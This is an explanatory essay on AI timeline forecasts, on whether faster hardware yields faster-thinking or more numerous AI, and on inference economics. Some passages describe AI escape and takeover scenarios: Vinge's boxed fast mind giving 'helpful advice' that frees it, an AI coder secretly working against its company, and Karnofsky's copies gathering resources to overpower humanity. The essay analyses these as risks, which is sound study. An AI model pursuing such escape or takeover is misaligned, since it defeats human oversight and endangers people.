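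In 2022 she moved her own median ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her first reason, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was that AI might transform the world once it could do most AI research, since it could then speed up the invention of everything else. She had also become more confident that training on short tasks would be enough. Near the end of the list, she corrected her hardware figures because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computing as she had assumed. Hardware therefore explained rather little of the shift, most of which came from her new views about what AI would have to learn.

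### Yudkowsky's objection

In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued that no comparison with biology could establish when human-level AI would arrive. He wrote an imaginary conversation with Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* had predicted it for about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations a second by then. They reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

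Yudkowsky argued that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a steady curve. He illustrated this with his own joke law, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

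Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake in a more elaborate form. In his view, the compute needed to create a mind falls whenever researchers discover a better method, so it can't be determined by studying brains. He was confident that a skilled enough builder could make a human-level mind that used fewer operations per second than a brain, because evolution had had little time to make general intelligence efficient. He also expected researchers to find new methods well before the 2050s, so he thought Cotra's date was too late.

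*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) defends this objection by explaining when rough estimates work. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But the method fails if one guess is unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. In the evolution anchor, the essay's example, nematodes (tiny worms) account for more than 90% of the computation, but how much they computed has no bearing on how humans evolved.

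Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that such oddities did little harm. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours to days. This answers the objection about worms but not Yudkowsky's main point, because the remaining anchor still assumes a particular way of training, and a better way could need much less compute.

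### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the biological anchors report did not make. One was that its compute estimates were a complete forecast of when AI would arrive. He granted many of the weaknesses. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the method "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle, which it probably isn't. Developers also need suitable training data and good algorithms. He did not expect anyone to create transformative AI in one giant training run. He thought it more likely that many narrower systems would spread through the economy, attract money and gradually take over more of scientific research.

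One admirer of Cotra's report compared it to a climate model, in contrast to simpler methods that extend a curve of past temperatures. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because a climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, while her model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter.

He thought the report was still useful for setting bounds. It projected that by 2060 developers could afford even the enormous training runs that the long-task anchors require. They would also have had about 40 years to improve their algorithms and collect data, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arrival at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036 he put it at 10% or more, but had little sympathy for estimates above 50%.

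The later bounds hold up fairly well against Yudkowsky's objection, because if crude training works at all, a better method can only bring the date forward. But a discovery could cut the compute requirement at any time, so forecasting from compute gives much weaker grounds for saying that AI will probably not arrive by 2036. Opinion has also moved most on these earlier dates. Alexander reports that most current forecasts for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

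### What the report got right and wrong

Alexander defends Cotra mainly by arguing that hardware mattered as much as she had expected. Much of the improvement in AI since 2020 came from giant data centres, and her projections of spending and computing prices were fairly close. No new approach had replaced deep learning, the training of large neural networks, when he wrote in February 2026.

Her large error was about software. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but Alexander cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 200%, or a tripling. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match one of them, AlexNet, fell about 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because many researchers had worked directly on image recognition, while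 nobody could yet work directly on a system that didn't exist. She warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

In the simplified calculation above, a tripling each year brings the cost down to a trillion dollars in about 10 years instead of 26. The full models are almost as sensitive. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of Cotra's model that let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures for compute and algorithms into it in 2025, the result was 2030.

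The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had made the criticism closest to the hardware-only scenario, arguing that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue, since enough doublings would make any amount of computation affordable. Alexander answers that the model still has to calculate how many doublings are needed, and that powerful AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's Law fails. He agrees with Nostalgebraist that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly known numbers. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had already changed several of the model's numbers and got a median forecast of 2036.

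Yudkowsky's prediction of new methods has also partly come true. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them do more calculation while working on an answer, which researchers call test-time compute. *Contra Alexander* credits this with much of the recent acceleration. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier numbered models had each taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A reader replied that the extra calculation soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits the gain. Because the technique changed how developers use hardware, it supports Yudkowsky's claim that hardware requirements depend on the method. But it also increased the amount of hardware they need to run their models, so it doesn't show that hardware had stopped mattering.

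### What forecasters use in 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, praised Cotra's framework but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates of the compute needed. His group now derives these estimates from the performance of existing AI systems. Its main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

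The AI Futures Project first used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time the task takes a skilled person. This length has been growing quickly, but nobody knows what length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

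Its authors prefer uplift. In a simple version of their model, the gain over working without AI, or uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings:

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months.

By this calculation, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. The calculation includes no figure for chips, though the doubling rate depends partly on how fast compute grows.

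The starting value is uncertain. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI made them four times as fast, but they may well be overestimating. A METR study found that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, which METR thought too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds about a year to the result. The assumption that the doubling will continue at the same rate matters more, and there is little history to test it against.

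The group fits a curve to past revenue growth and guesses how much the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to customers, so it is an indirect measure of AI ability. All three measures give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for confidence. But the group chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured the answers it already expected.

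Compute is still an important part of the full model. The three measures determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder will need. The model then uses the growth of compute, the supply of researchers and the help AI gives them to project when developers will have that much. If data centres grow more slowly, the projected date is later. The AI Futures Project expects growth in both compute and the number of researchers to slow over time, which is one reason its forecasts include a long tail of late dates.

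Forecasters disagree about when such a slowdown will begin. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that compute growth would start slowing around 2029. If Kokotajlo's dates are right, a slowdown that begins in 2027 could delay the Automated Coder, but one that begins in 2029 would come too late to affect it. In 2022, Cotra expected that if the spending boom ended without transformative AI, the chance of its arriving in any given year would rise more slowly or fall, because the inputs would no longer be growing so fast.

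### When AI arrives and why it might be dangerous

A hardware trend can help predict when powerful AI will arrive, but it gives no reason to think the AI will be dangerous. Cotra's calculation uses the size of a network, the length of its tasks, the price of computing, the budgets of developers and the efficiency of algorithms. It does not include the system's goals or whether people will be able to control it. Karnofsky's chart of what might follow transformative AI includes both a world of misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of humans, and a stable civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. Which outcome occurs does not depend on whether transformative AI arrives in 2036 or 2055.

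An AI that replaces a company's engineers could also count as an Automated Coder whether it reliably follows instructions or secretly works against the company. If the price of computing fell twice as fast, the forecast would give an earlier date for either.

Safety researchers care about the forecast date because it indicates how long they have to prepare. After revising her forecast in 2022, Cotra expected to recruit people to AI safety work more forcefully. Her reasons for thinking the work was needed were not based on the price of chips. Yudkowsky is one of the people most convinced that AI could kill everyone, yet he rejected her forecasting method altogether.

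## Would a machine that only thinks faster be dangerous?

Bostrom expected in 1998 that a human-level machine would think twice as fast on a processor twice as fast. Its goals and the quality of its thinking would stay the same, so if only the hardware improves, speed alone would have to make the machine superhuman and dangerous. That might happen if the machine already matched a capable human, ran thousands of times faster than people and had goals that conflicted with theirs. Speed would help a weaker mind much less, and even a very fast mind would have to wait for slow physical processes such as experiments.

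### Faster minds and better minds

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Running the mind a million times faster than normal would fit those thousand years into about nine hours, but it would not make such insight more likely.

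Vinge used "weak superhumanity" to mean a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" meant something more than speed that he found hard to describe. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned the weak kind, and that people could make better guesses about the future by thinking about the strong kind. He did not think faster hardware was the most important part of the change, but the steady improvement of computers was his main reason for expecting greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

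Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, so it is best at tasks that they can divide among themselves.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer, so it can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

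The guide compares these with a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better ones. The differences matter. Someone who thinks and types ten times as fast might find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, if the web pages also load faster, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one.

Bostrom also argued that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A speed superintelligence with the abilities of a good AI researcher could spend centuries of its own time designing a smarter mind. The dog in Vinge's example could not do this at any speed, because it can't do AI research. Speed is therefore much more valuable to a mind that can already improve on its own design.

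Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a superhuman mind could differ from a human one in more than speed. He rejects the idea, found in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and he thinks some could never learn it. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann with pencil and paper by following simple rules. They would produce von Neumann's answers and still not understand linear algebra.

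However, speed can make up for poor judgement in some tasks. When Garry Kasparov played Deep Blue, he examined about two moves a second, while the computer examined an enormous number. Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov's ability to compete at all shows how efficiently his brain worked. But Deep Blue won in 1997, mostly by searching faster. It knew the rules exactly and could simulate every move. A fast but mediocre scientist or strategist would rarely have those advantages.

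### The speed explosion

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the name "speed explosion" to a process in which faster computers speed up their own designers. It differs from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Suppose that human-level AIs design processors, and that it takes them two years of work to double the speed. They move to the new processors and do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

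2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In theory, the machines go through infinitely many doublings before the four years are over. Chalmers traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Yudkowsky stated it briefly in a 1996 article that he later marked as obsolete.

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and he does not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. He also considers the two together, in an example where each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which take just under four years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent, if anyone can measure intelligence on such a scale. The laws of physics would stop the series before it reached infinity, but Chalmers thinks human thought is probably nowhere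 near the physical limits. He did not use the argument to predict when AI would arrive. He thought software was the largest obstacle, so hardware trends were a poor guide to the date.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in December 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, to show how much depends on the strength of the feedback. He described a man who earns $100,000 a year and buys one bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises his income slightly but never makes it grow faster. If he reinvested every payment, his wealth would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky thought engineers who merely use computers resemble the man with one bond, so he expected much newer computers to make almost no difference to how fast Intel improved its chips.

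He then supposed that the engineers themselves were simulated people running on the chips they designed. Their customers and investors would run on the same chips, and robots would give them equally fast hands and eyes. Two clocks now matter. Let *t* be calendar time and *y* the total time that the engineers have experienced. In the ordinary world the two are the same, and Moore's Law gives a computer speed of *s* = eᵗ in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumed that progress really depends on how long the engineers have worked by their own clock, so that *s* = eʸ. But the speed of the chips also determines how fast their clock runs, so d*y*/d*t* = *s*. Together these give

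d*y*/d*t* = eʸ, with the solution *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

*C* is a constant that depends on the starting point. As the date approaches *C*, the quantity in brackets shrinks to zero and *y* grows without limit. Exponential growth, by contrast, gives a finite value on every date.

The same process is easier to follow in steps. If the first doubling takes 18 months, the second takes 9 and the third 4.5:

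| Doublings completed | Length of the latest doubling | Total time elapsed | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 18 months | 2 times |
| 2 | 9 months | 27 months | 4 times |
| 3 | 4.5 months | 31.5 months | 8 times |
| 4 | 2.25 months | 33.75 months | 16 times |
| 10 | about 1 day | 35.96 months | 1,024 times |

The total approaches 36 months but never passes it. These steps assume that the engineers get faster chips only at the end of each doubling. In the equation, the engineers speed up continuously, so the limit comes sooner, after 18 ÷ ln 2, or about 26 months.

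Yudkowsky knew that no real computer could reach infinite speed. He also considered what would happen if chip progress stopped until the engineers found a breakthrough, which took them ten years by their own clock. If they were running on chips 64 times as fast as at the start, the delay would last only about 57 days on the calendar. A permanent physical limit on chip speed would end the acceleration.

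The simulated people would hardly notice any of this. To them, each doubling would still take 18 months, and only the planets would seem to slow down. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, makes the point more generally. If minds and everything around them speed up together, those inside notice nothing and make the same discoveries in the same order as before. Only a slower observer outside sees an explosion. This shows that speed adds no new kind of ability, but it would not reassure humans, who would be the slow observers outside.

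### Why Yudkowsky did not believe the model

Yudkowsky wrote that the scenario was "not the tiniest bit realistic". As computing became cheaper, people would create more simulated researchers as well as faster ones, and some buyers would pay extra for the fastest. Someone would also try altering the simulated people to make them more intelligent, and the simulated people would then start altering themselves. The model also left out how a whole civilisation had come to run on its own chips.

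Yudkowsky's main complaint about the equation for speed was that it avoided the hard part of the problem, which is what happens when minds get smarter. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one. Yudkowsky concluded that better-designed, larger, faster and more numerous minds all bring different gains. An equation for speed doesn't show how large the gain from better design would be.

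Readers mostly attacked the other half of the essay, about ordinary engineers who only use computers. A commenter named Jed wrote that he had worked at Intel, including two years in the department that develops manufacturing processes. He said more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion. The slowest chains of signals in a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the physics of the circuits. With better simulations, they can leave smaller safety margins. Intel couldn't just link many old computers together, as Yudkowsky had suggested, because software that runs well on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change.

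Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily the engineers depended on physics simulations. Jed guessed that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete each design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was much less confident about manufacturing, because making transistors smaller takes many physical experiments, and faster computers would not speed up most of them. He therefore cautiously assumed that manufacturing would improve no faster than before. Intel could then try far more designs, including much stranger ones, but it could not fit more transistors on a chip.

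Tim Tyler, whose claim Yudkowsky had set out to refute, thought it was a mistake to look at Intel alone, because its chips also help people elsewhere who write the software Intel uses and design the other parts of its computers. If Tyler and Jed were right, the feedback was stronger than Yudkowsky had guessed. It was still much weaker than in the 36-month scenario, because human engineers don't think faster when they get a new computer.

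By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI would gain more from better algorithms, and would spread to existing computers before waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory. Whether AI could improve itself quickly in this way is a question about software.

### How speed could be decisive

A machine that runs at a constant speed can still be much faster than people. Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. In a passage reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he says an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work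 in one working day.

Bostrom's figures are roughly right. An afternoon of five hours at 10,000 times normal speed is 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep. He also says the outside world would seem so slow that the emulation could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A one-metre fall takes a little under half a second, so it would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

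Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a similar claim about AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Spectator's review reports that they think a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month, which would make it about 12,000 times as fast as a person. The book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, shows where a figure of this size comes from. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second. Even if imitating one firing took 1,000 switches in a row, the machine would be faster by a factor of

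1,000,000,000 ÷ (100 × 1,000) = 10,000.

The supplement offers this as an estimate of what existing transistors could do in principle, not as a prediction of how fast any particular AI will think. Today's language models perform a vast number of operations for each word or part of a word they produce, and *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that they therefore don't think faster than humans in any meaningful sense.

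If a machine did reach such speeds, it could act before people had time to respond. Yudkowsky distinguishes governments, which take weeks or months to react, from individuals, who can react in minutes but have less power. If a government debated for a week, a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human's would have almost two centuries to think. Much of what it might do in that time, such as writing software or planning, would not need a laboratory.

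Vinge argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine safely locked up, even if its only advantage was speed. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited access to data, while their masters thought a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. One year for the prisoner would be about 32 seconds for the masters, so they could not follow the prisoner's reasoning in real time. They could still refuse to act on advice until they had checked it, but they would lose much of the benefit of a fast adviser. The argument also assumes that the machine wants to escape, and speed gives it more time to plan but no reason to turn against its masters.

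Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that a strong advantage in only one or two respects may be enough for a group to dominate others. They mention the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no larger or better than those of the people they conquered. This example gives limited support to the claim about speed, because the conquistadors had better weapons, local allies and diseases to which the other side had no immunity, but they did not think faster. The case that speed would give a decisive advantage rests mainly on thought experiments, since nobody has met a human-level mind running at 10,000 times human speed.

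### What faster thinking cannot hurry

Amdahl's law shows how a slow step limits the benefit of speeding up all the others. It takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits the gain from adding processors. If a fraction *f* of a job can't go any faster, and the rest goes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

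1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Suppose that 20% of the time in a research project goes to experiments that nobody can speed up. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If they think a thousand times as fast, it goes slightly less than five times as fast. Infinitely fast thought would make it exactly five times as fast, because a five-year project would still need one year of experiments.

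Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of limit. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that minds a thousand times as fast as ours would not necessarily develop technology a thousand times as fast. They compare this with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

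Some AI safety researchers argue that intelligence lets scientists learn more from each experiment, choose more informative ones and run more of them at once. A machine that only thinks faster could do some of this, because it could spend years of its own time studying each result. But it would need a better mind to find a pattern that humans would never spot however long they looked.

Faster thinking would speed up some fields more than others. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that astronomers have to wait for telescopes and particle physicists for accelerators. Astronomers who thought twice as fast might get no more done, because they would still be short of telescope time. Mathematicians depend almost entirely on their own thinking. He suggested that most research is closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the main limit, staff would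 keep them running while the researchers slept.

This observation shows what limits research at current human speeds. If the researchers became a thousand times as fast, the instruments would soon hold them back, even in laboratories that now close at night. Yudkowsky expected a rational machine to respond by investing in faster instruments and robots. He acknowledged that building them takes longer than rewriting an algorithm and might slow an otherwise very fast intelligence explosion, but he thought the delay might still look short from outside. In 2013, he hoped that a machine could work out how proteins fold by thought alone and use this to design tiny molecular factories. That would require more than speed, since the machine would have to solve problems that human scientists had not.

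Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put these limits at the centre of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots doesn't help much if there are no planes left to fly. Amodei proposed asking in the same way how much more intelligence would help with a particular task, and what would hold it back once intelligence was plentiful. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive summary of his argument, lists five limits:

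- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet collected.
- Some systems are complex by nature.
- People may resist a change, or may have to take part in it.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but he expected them to speed up biology only about tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That is far less than the thousand years of work in a day that Bostrom's calculation allows. The two estimates are compatible because Bostrom was counting intellectual work, while Amodei was counting discoveries and treatments.

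In a similar idea from economics, two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits the benefit of having more of the other. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this to AI research, where experiments run on computers. Very fast researchers might then run short of computing power before they ran short of ideas.

### Why computing growth has changed life slowly

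In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten raised a historical objection on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Computing power had grown by about 60% a year for several decades, making it roughly ten billion times greater. This growth mattered a great deal, but it changed lives gradually and did not make people ten billion times happier. People have to find ways to use computing power for things they value for their own sake, such as health, and Felten thought that each doubling helped less than the one before.

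Felten gave computer chess as an example from AI. Players' strength is measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, although both hardware and chess algorithms were improving exponentially. Felten thought designing better machines might follow the same pattern. If the rate of improvement depended on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than in a straight line, and there would be no intelligence explosion.

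How to interpret the chess evidence depends partly on the rating scale. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point advantage means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating therefore multiplies a program's odds against any fixed opponent. Such a rise also took computers from weaker than the world champion to far stronger. Machines can therefore overtake people even if diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion.

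Felten's history of computing also covers a period when humans did most of the thinking. They decided what to calculate, interpreted the results and put them to use at the same speed as before. By Amdahl's law, their pace would have kept the overall gain small even if computers had become infinitely fast. Fast machines that took over the thinking would remove that limit, though people would still have to wait for experiments, factories and one another.

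## Does more hardware give faster thinking or more copies?

More hardware mostly gives more copies. Since the mid-2000s, engineers have found it much easier to make chips do more calculations at once than to speed up a single chain of steps. A company that doubles its chips can run about twice as many copies of an AI system, but each copy will hardly think faster. Any danger from plentiful hardware is therefore more likely to come from a huge number of AI copies working at once than from one extremely fast mind.

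### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained the pattern in 1974, and engineers call it Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Capacitance determines how much charge has to move at each switch, and smaller transistors have less of it. Suppose that a new generation of chips shrinks every dimension by 30% and lowers the voltage by 30% too. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use is then

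0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

times what it was. The transistor also takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip of the same size. The new chip runs 40% faster than the old one and uses no more power.

This worked only while the voltage kept falling. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) describes two limits. Engineers had difficulty getting below one volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked a lot of current once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays the same in the calculation above, each transistor uses as much power as before (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1), so twice as many transistors give off twice as much heat. Lecture slides from the University of Missouri–St. Louis put the practical limit since 2006 at around 4 billion cycles a second.

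Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on each chip, and from about 2004 they used them to add processor cores. GPUs took the same approach much further. Parallel compute therefore kept growing, while serial speed improved much more slowly. By Amdahl's law, serial speed limits how fast a whole job can run.

The end of Dennard scaling also affected communication between chips. The online text *Dennard scaling* explains that the switches that direct network traffic are processors, so the delay in passing a message has almost stopped shrinking. Moving data now uses more power than calculating with it. Both facts matter for language models, which move a great deal of data for every word they produce.

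### One stream of text or many

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, and calculate with them. It can't simply work on the next hundred tokens at once, because each depends on the ones before. Fetching the weights usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so for one stream of text on one chip

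tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can read from its memory each second. If a model has 100 gigabytes of weights, and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second and must read all the weights to generate each token, one user can't get more than 80 tokens a second. But once the chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for many users. If it serves 50 users together, each still gets about 80 tokens a second, and the total is about 4,000.

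Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates how many streams can run together before they slow down. Each token takes as long as the slower of two steps, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic for all the streams. With his figures for Nvidia's H100 chip and weights of two bytes each, the two steps take equal time at about 300 streams. Adding a stream therefore has almost no effect on speed until there are about 300, after which each addition slows every stream.

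Long tasks make copies more expensive. A model keeps a stored record of the text it is working on, and it has to reread this record for every new token. Unlike the weights, the record belongs to one stream. For a text of 100,000 tokens, Erdil's figures give 36 gigabytes for the model Mistral Large 2 and about 6 gigabytes for DeepSeek-V3, which stores its record more compactly. Suppose that each of the 50 streams above had a 6-gigabyte record, and that the chip had room for them all. It would then have to read

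100 + 50 × 6 = 400 gigabytes

for each round of tokens. The total would fall from 4,000 tokens a second to 1,000, and each stream would get 20. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, often has to keep track of a lot of text, so the cheap copies in the first calculation are a best case.

A company can also split one model across several chips, each of which reads only part of the weights. This does speed up a single stream, up to a point. The chips have to combine their partial results about four times in each layer of the model, and each exchange has to finish before the next calculation begins. Llama 2 70B, a model with 80 layers, needs 320 exchanges per token. Erdil assumes that even the quickest exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, so the delays alone add up to

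320 × 6.8 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds per token.

That limits the stream to about 460 tokens a second, even if reading and arithmetic take no time. Exchanges among more chips also take longer, so adding chips eventually slows the model. In a simple version of Erdil's calculation, the similar Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 chips.

Newer chips have helped more with cost than with speed. Erdil's full model gives these results for Llama 3 70B on three successive generations of Nvidia chips:

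| Chip | Top speed of one stream | Chips needed for that speed |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 105 tokens a second | 102 |
| A100 | 132 tokens a second | 32 |
| H100 | 152 tokens a second | 24 |

Over two generations, speed rose by 45%, while the number of chips needed fell by more than three quarters. Erdil's rule of thumb is that each hardware generation lets a model write about 25% faster at the same cost per token. After ten generations at that rate, a single stream would be about nine times as fast. Bostrom imagined a speed superintelligence running at 10,000 times human speed.

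### How to speed up a single stream

Developers can do better than this by changing the method as well as the chip. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token and lets the small model continue. The method leaves the statistical pattern of the large model's output unchanged. If the large model accepts each token with a probability of 80% and the draft is five tokens long, a round yields on average

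(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens.

Speculative decoding uses parallel compute to make a large model write faster. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in parallel instead of writing them one at a time. Erdil estimates that this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second at a similar cost. The gain is limited by how well the small model guesses, so it is likely to be smallest where the large model's next token is hardest to predict.

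Another approach is to read fewer bytes. Storing each weight with half as many digits cuts the time per token by around 20%. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a model of this kind, can reach 215 tokens a second on H100 chips, against 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. But when many users share the chips, their tokens use different parts of the model, so the chips read nearly all of it.

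Specialised chips can keep the weights in much faster memory. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100. Yet Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, because the delays between chips remained. Each Groq chip also holds only about 230 megabytes, so a large model needs a great many of them.

With all of these methods, companies must still choose between running each copy faster and running more copies. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculates that a typical efficient arrangement has 8 chips serving 58 users at 61 tokens a second each. At the highest possible speed, 48 chips serve one user at 122 tokens a second. That user gets twice the speed for about 350 times as much hardware. A company could give up a little of that speed to serve several users, but each gain in speed would still require much more hardware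 per user. Unless somebody urgently wants one very fast worker, a company with spare chips will usually run more copies.

### Karnofsky's army of copies

Many accounts of AI takeover involve a machine far cleverer than any human. Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity, because they could come to outnumber people and control more resources.

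He used Cotra's framework, in which training an AI takes far more compute than running it. He supposed that someone around 2036 would spend 10³⁰ FLOP to train the first system that could do anything a person can do while working remotely. He also supposed that the system would need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could then run the system for

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds,

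or about 300 million years. The developer could use it to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and around 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky sees this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run on less compute. If they did both, their number might soon reach billions. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation through the internet. People would have good reason to worry about such attackers even if they were no cleverer than anyone on Earth.

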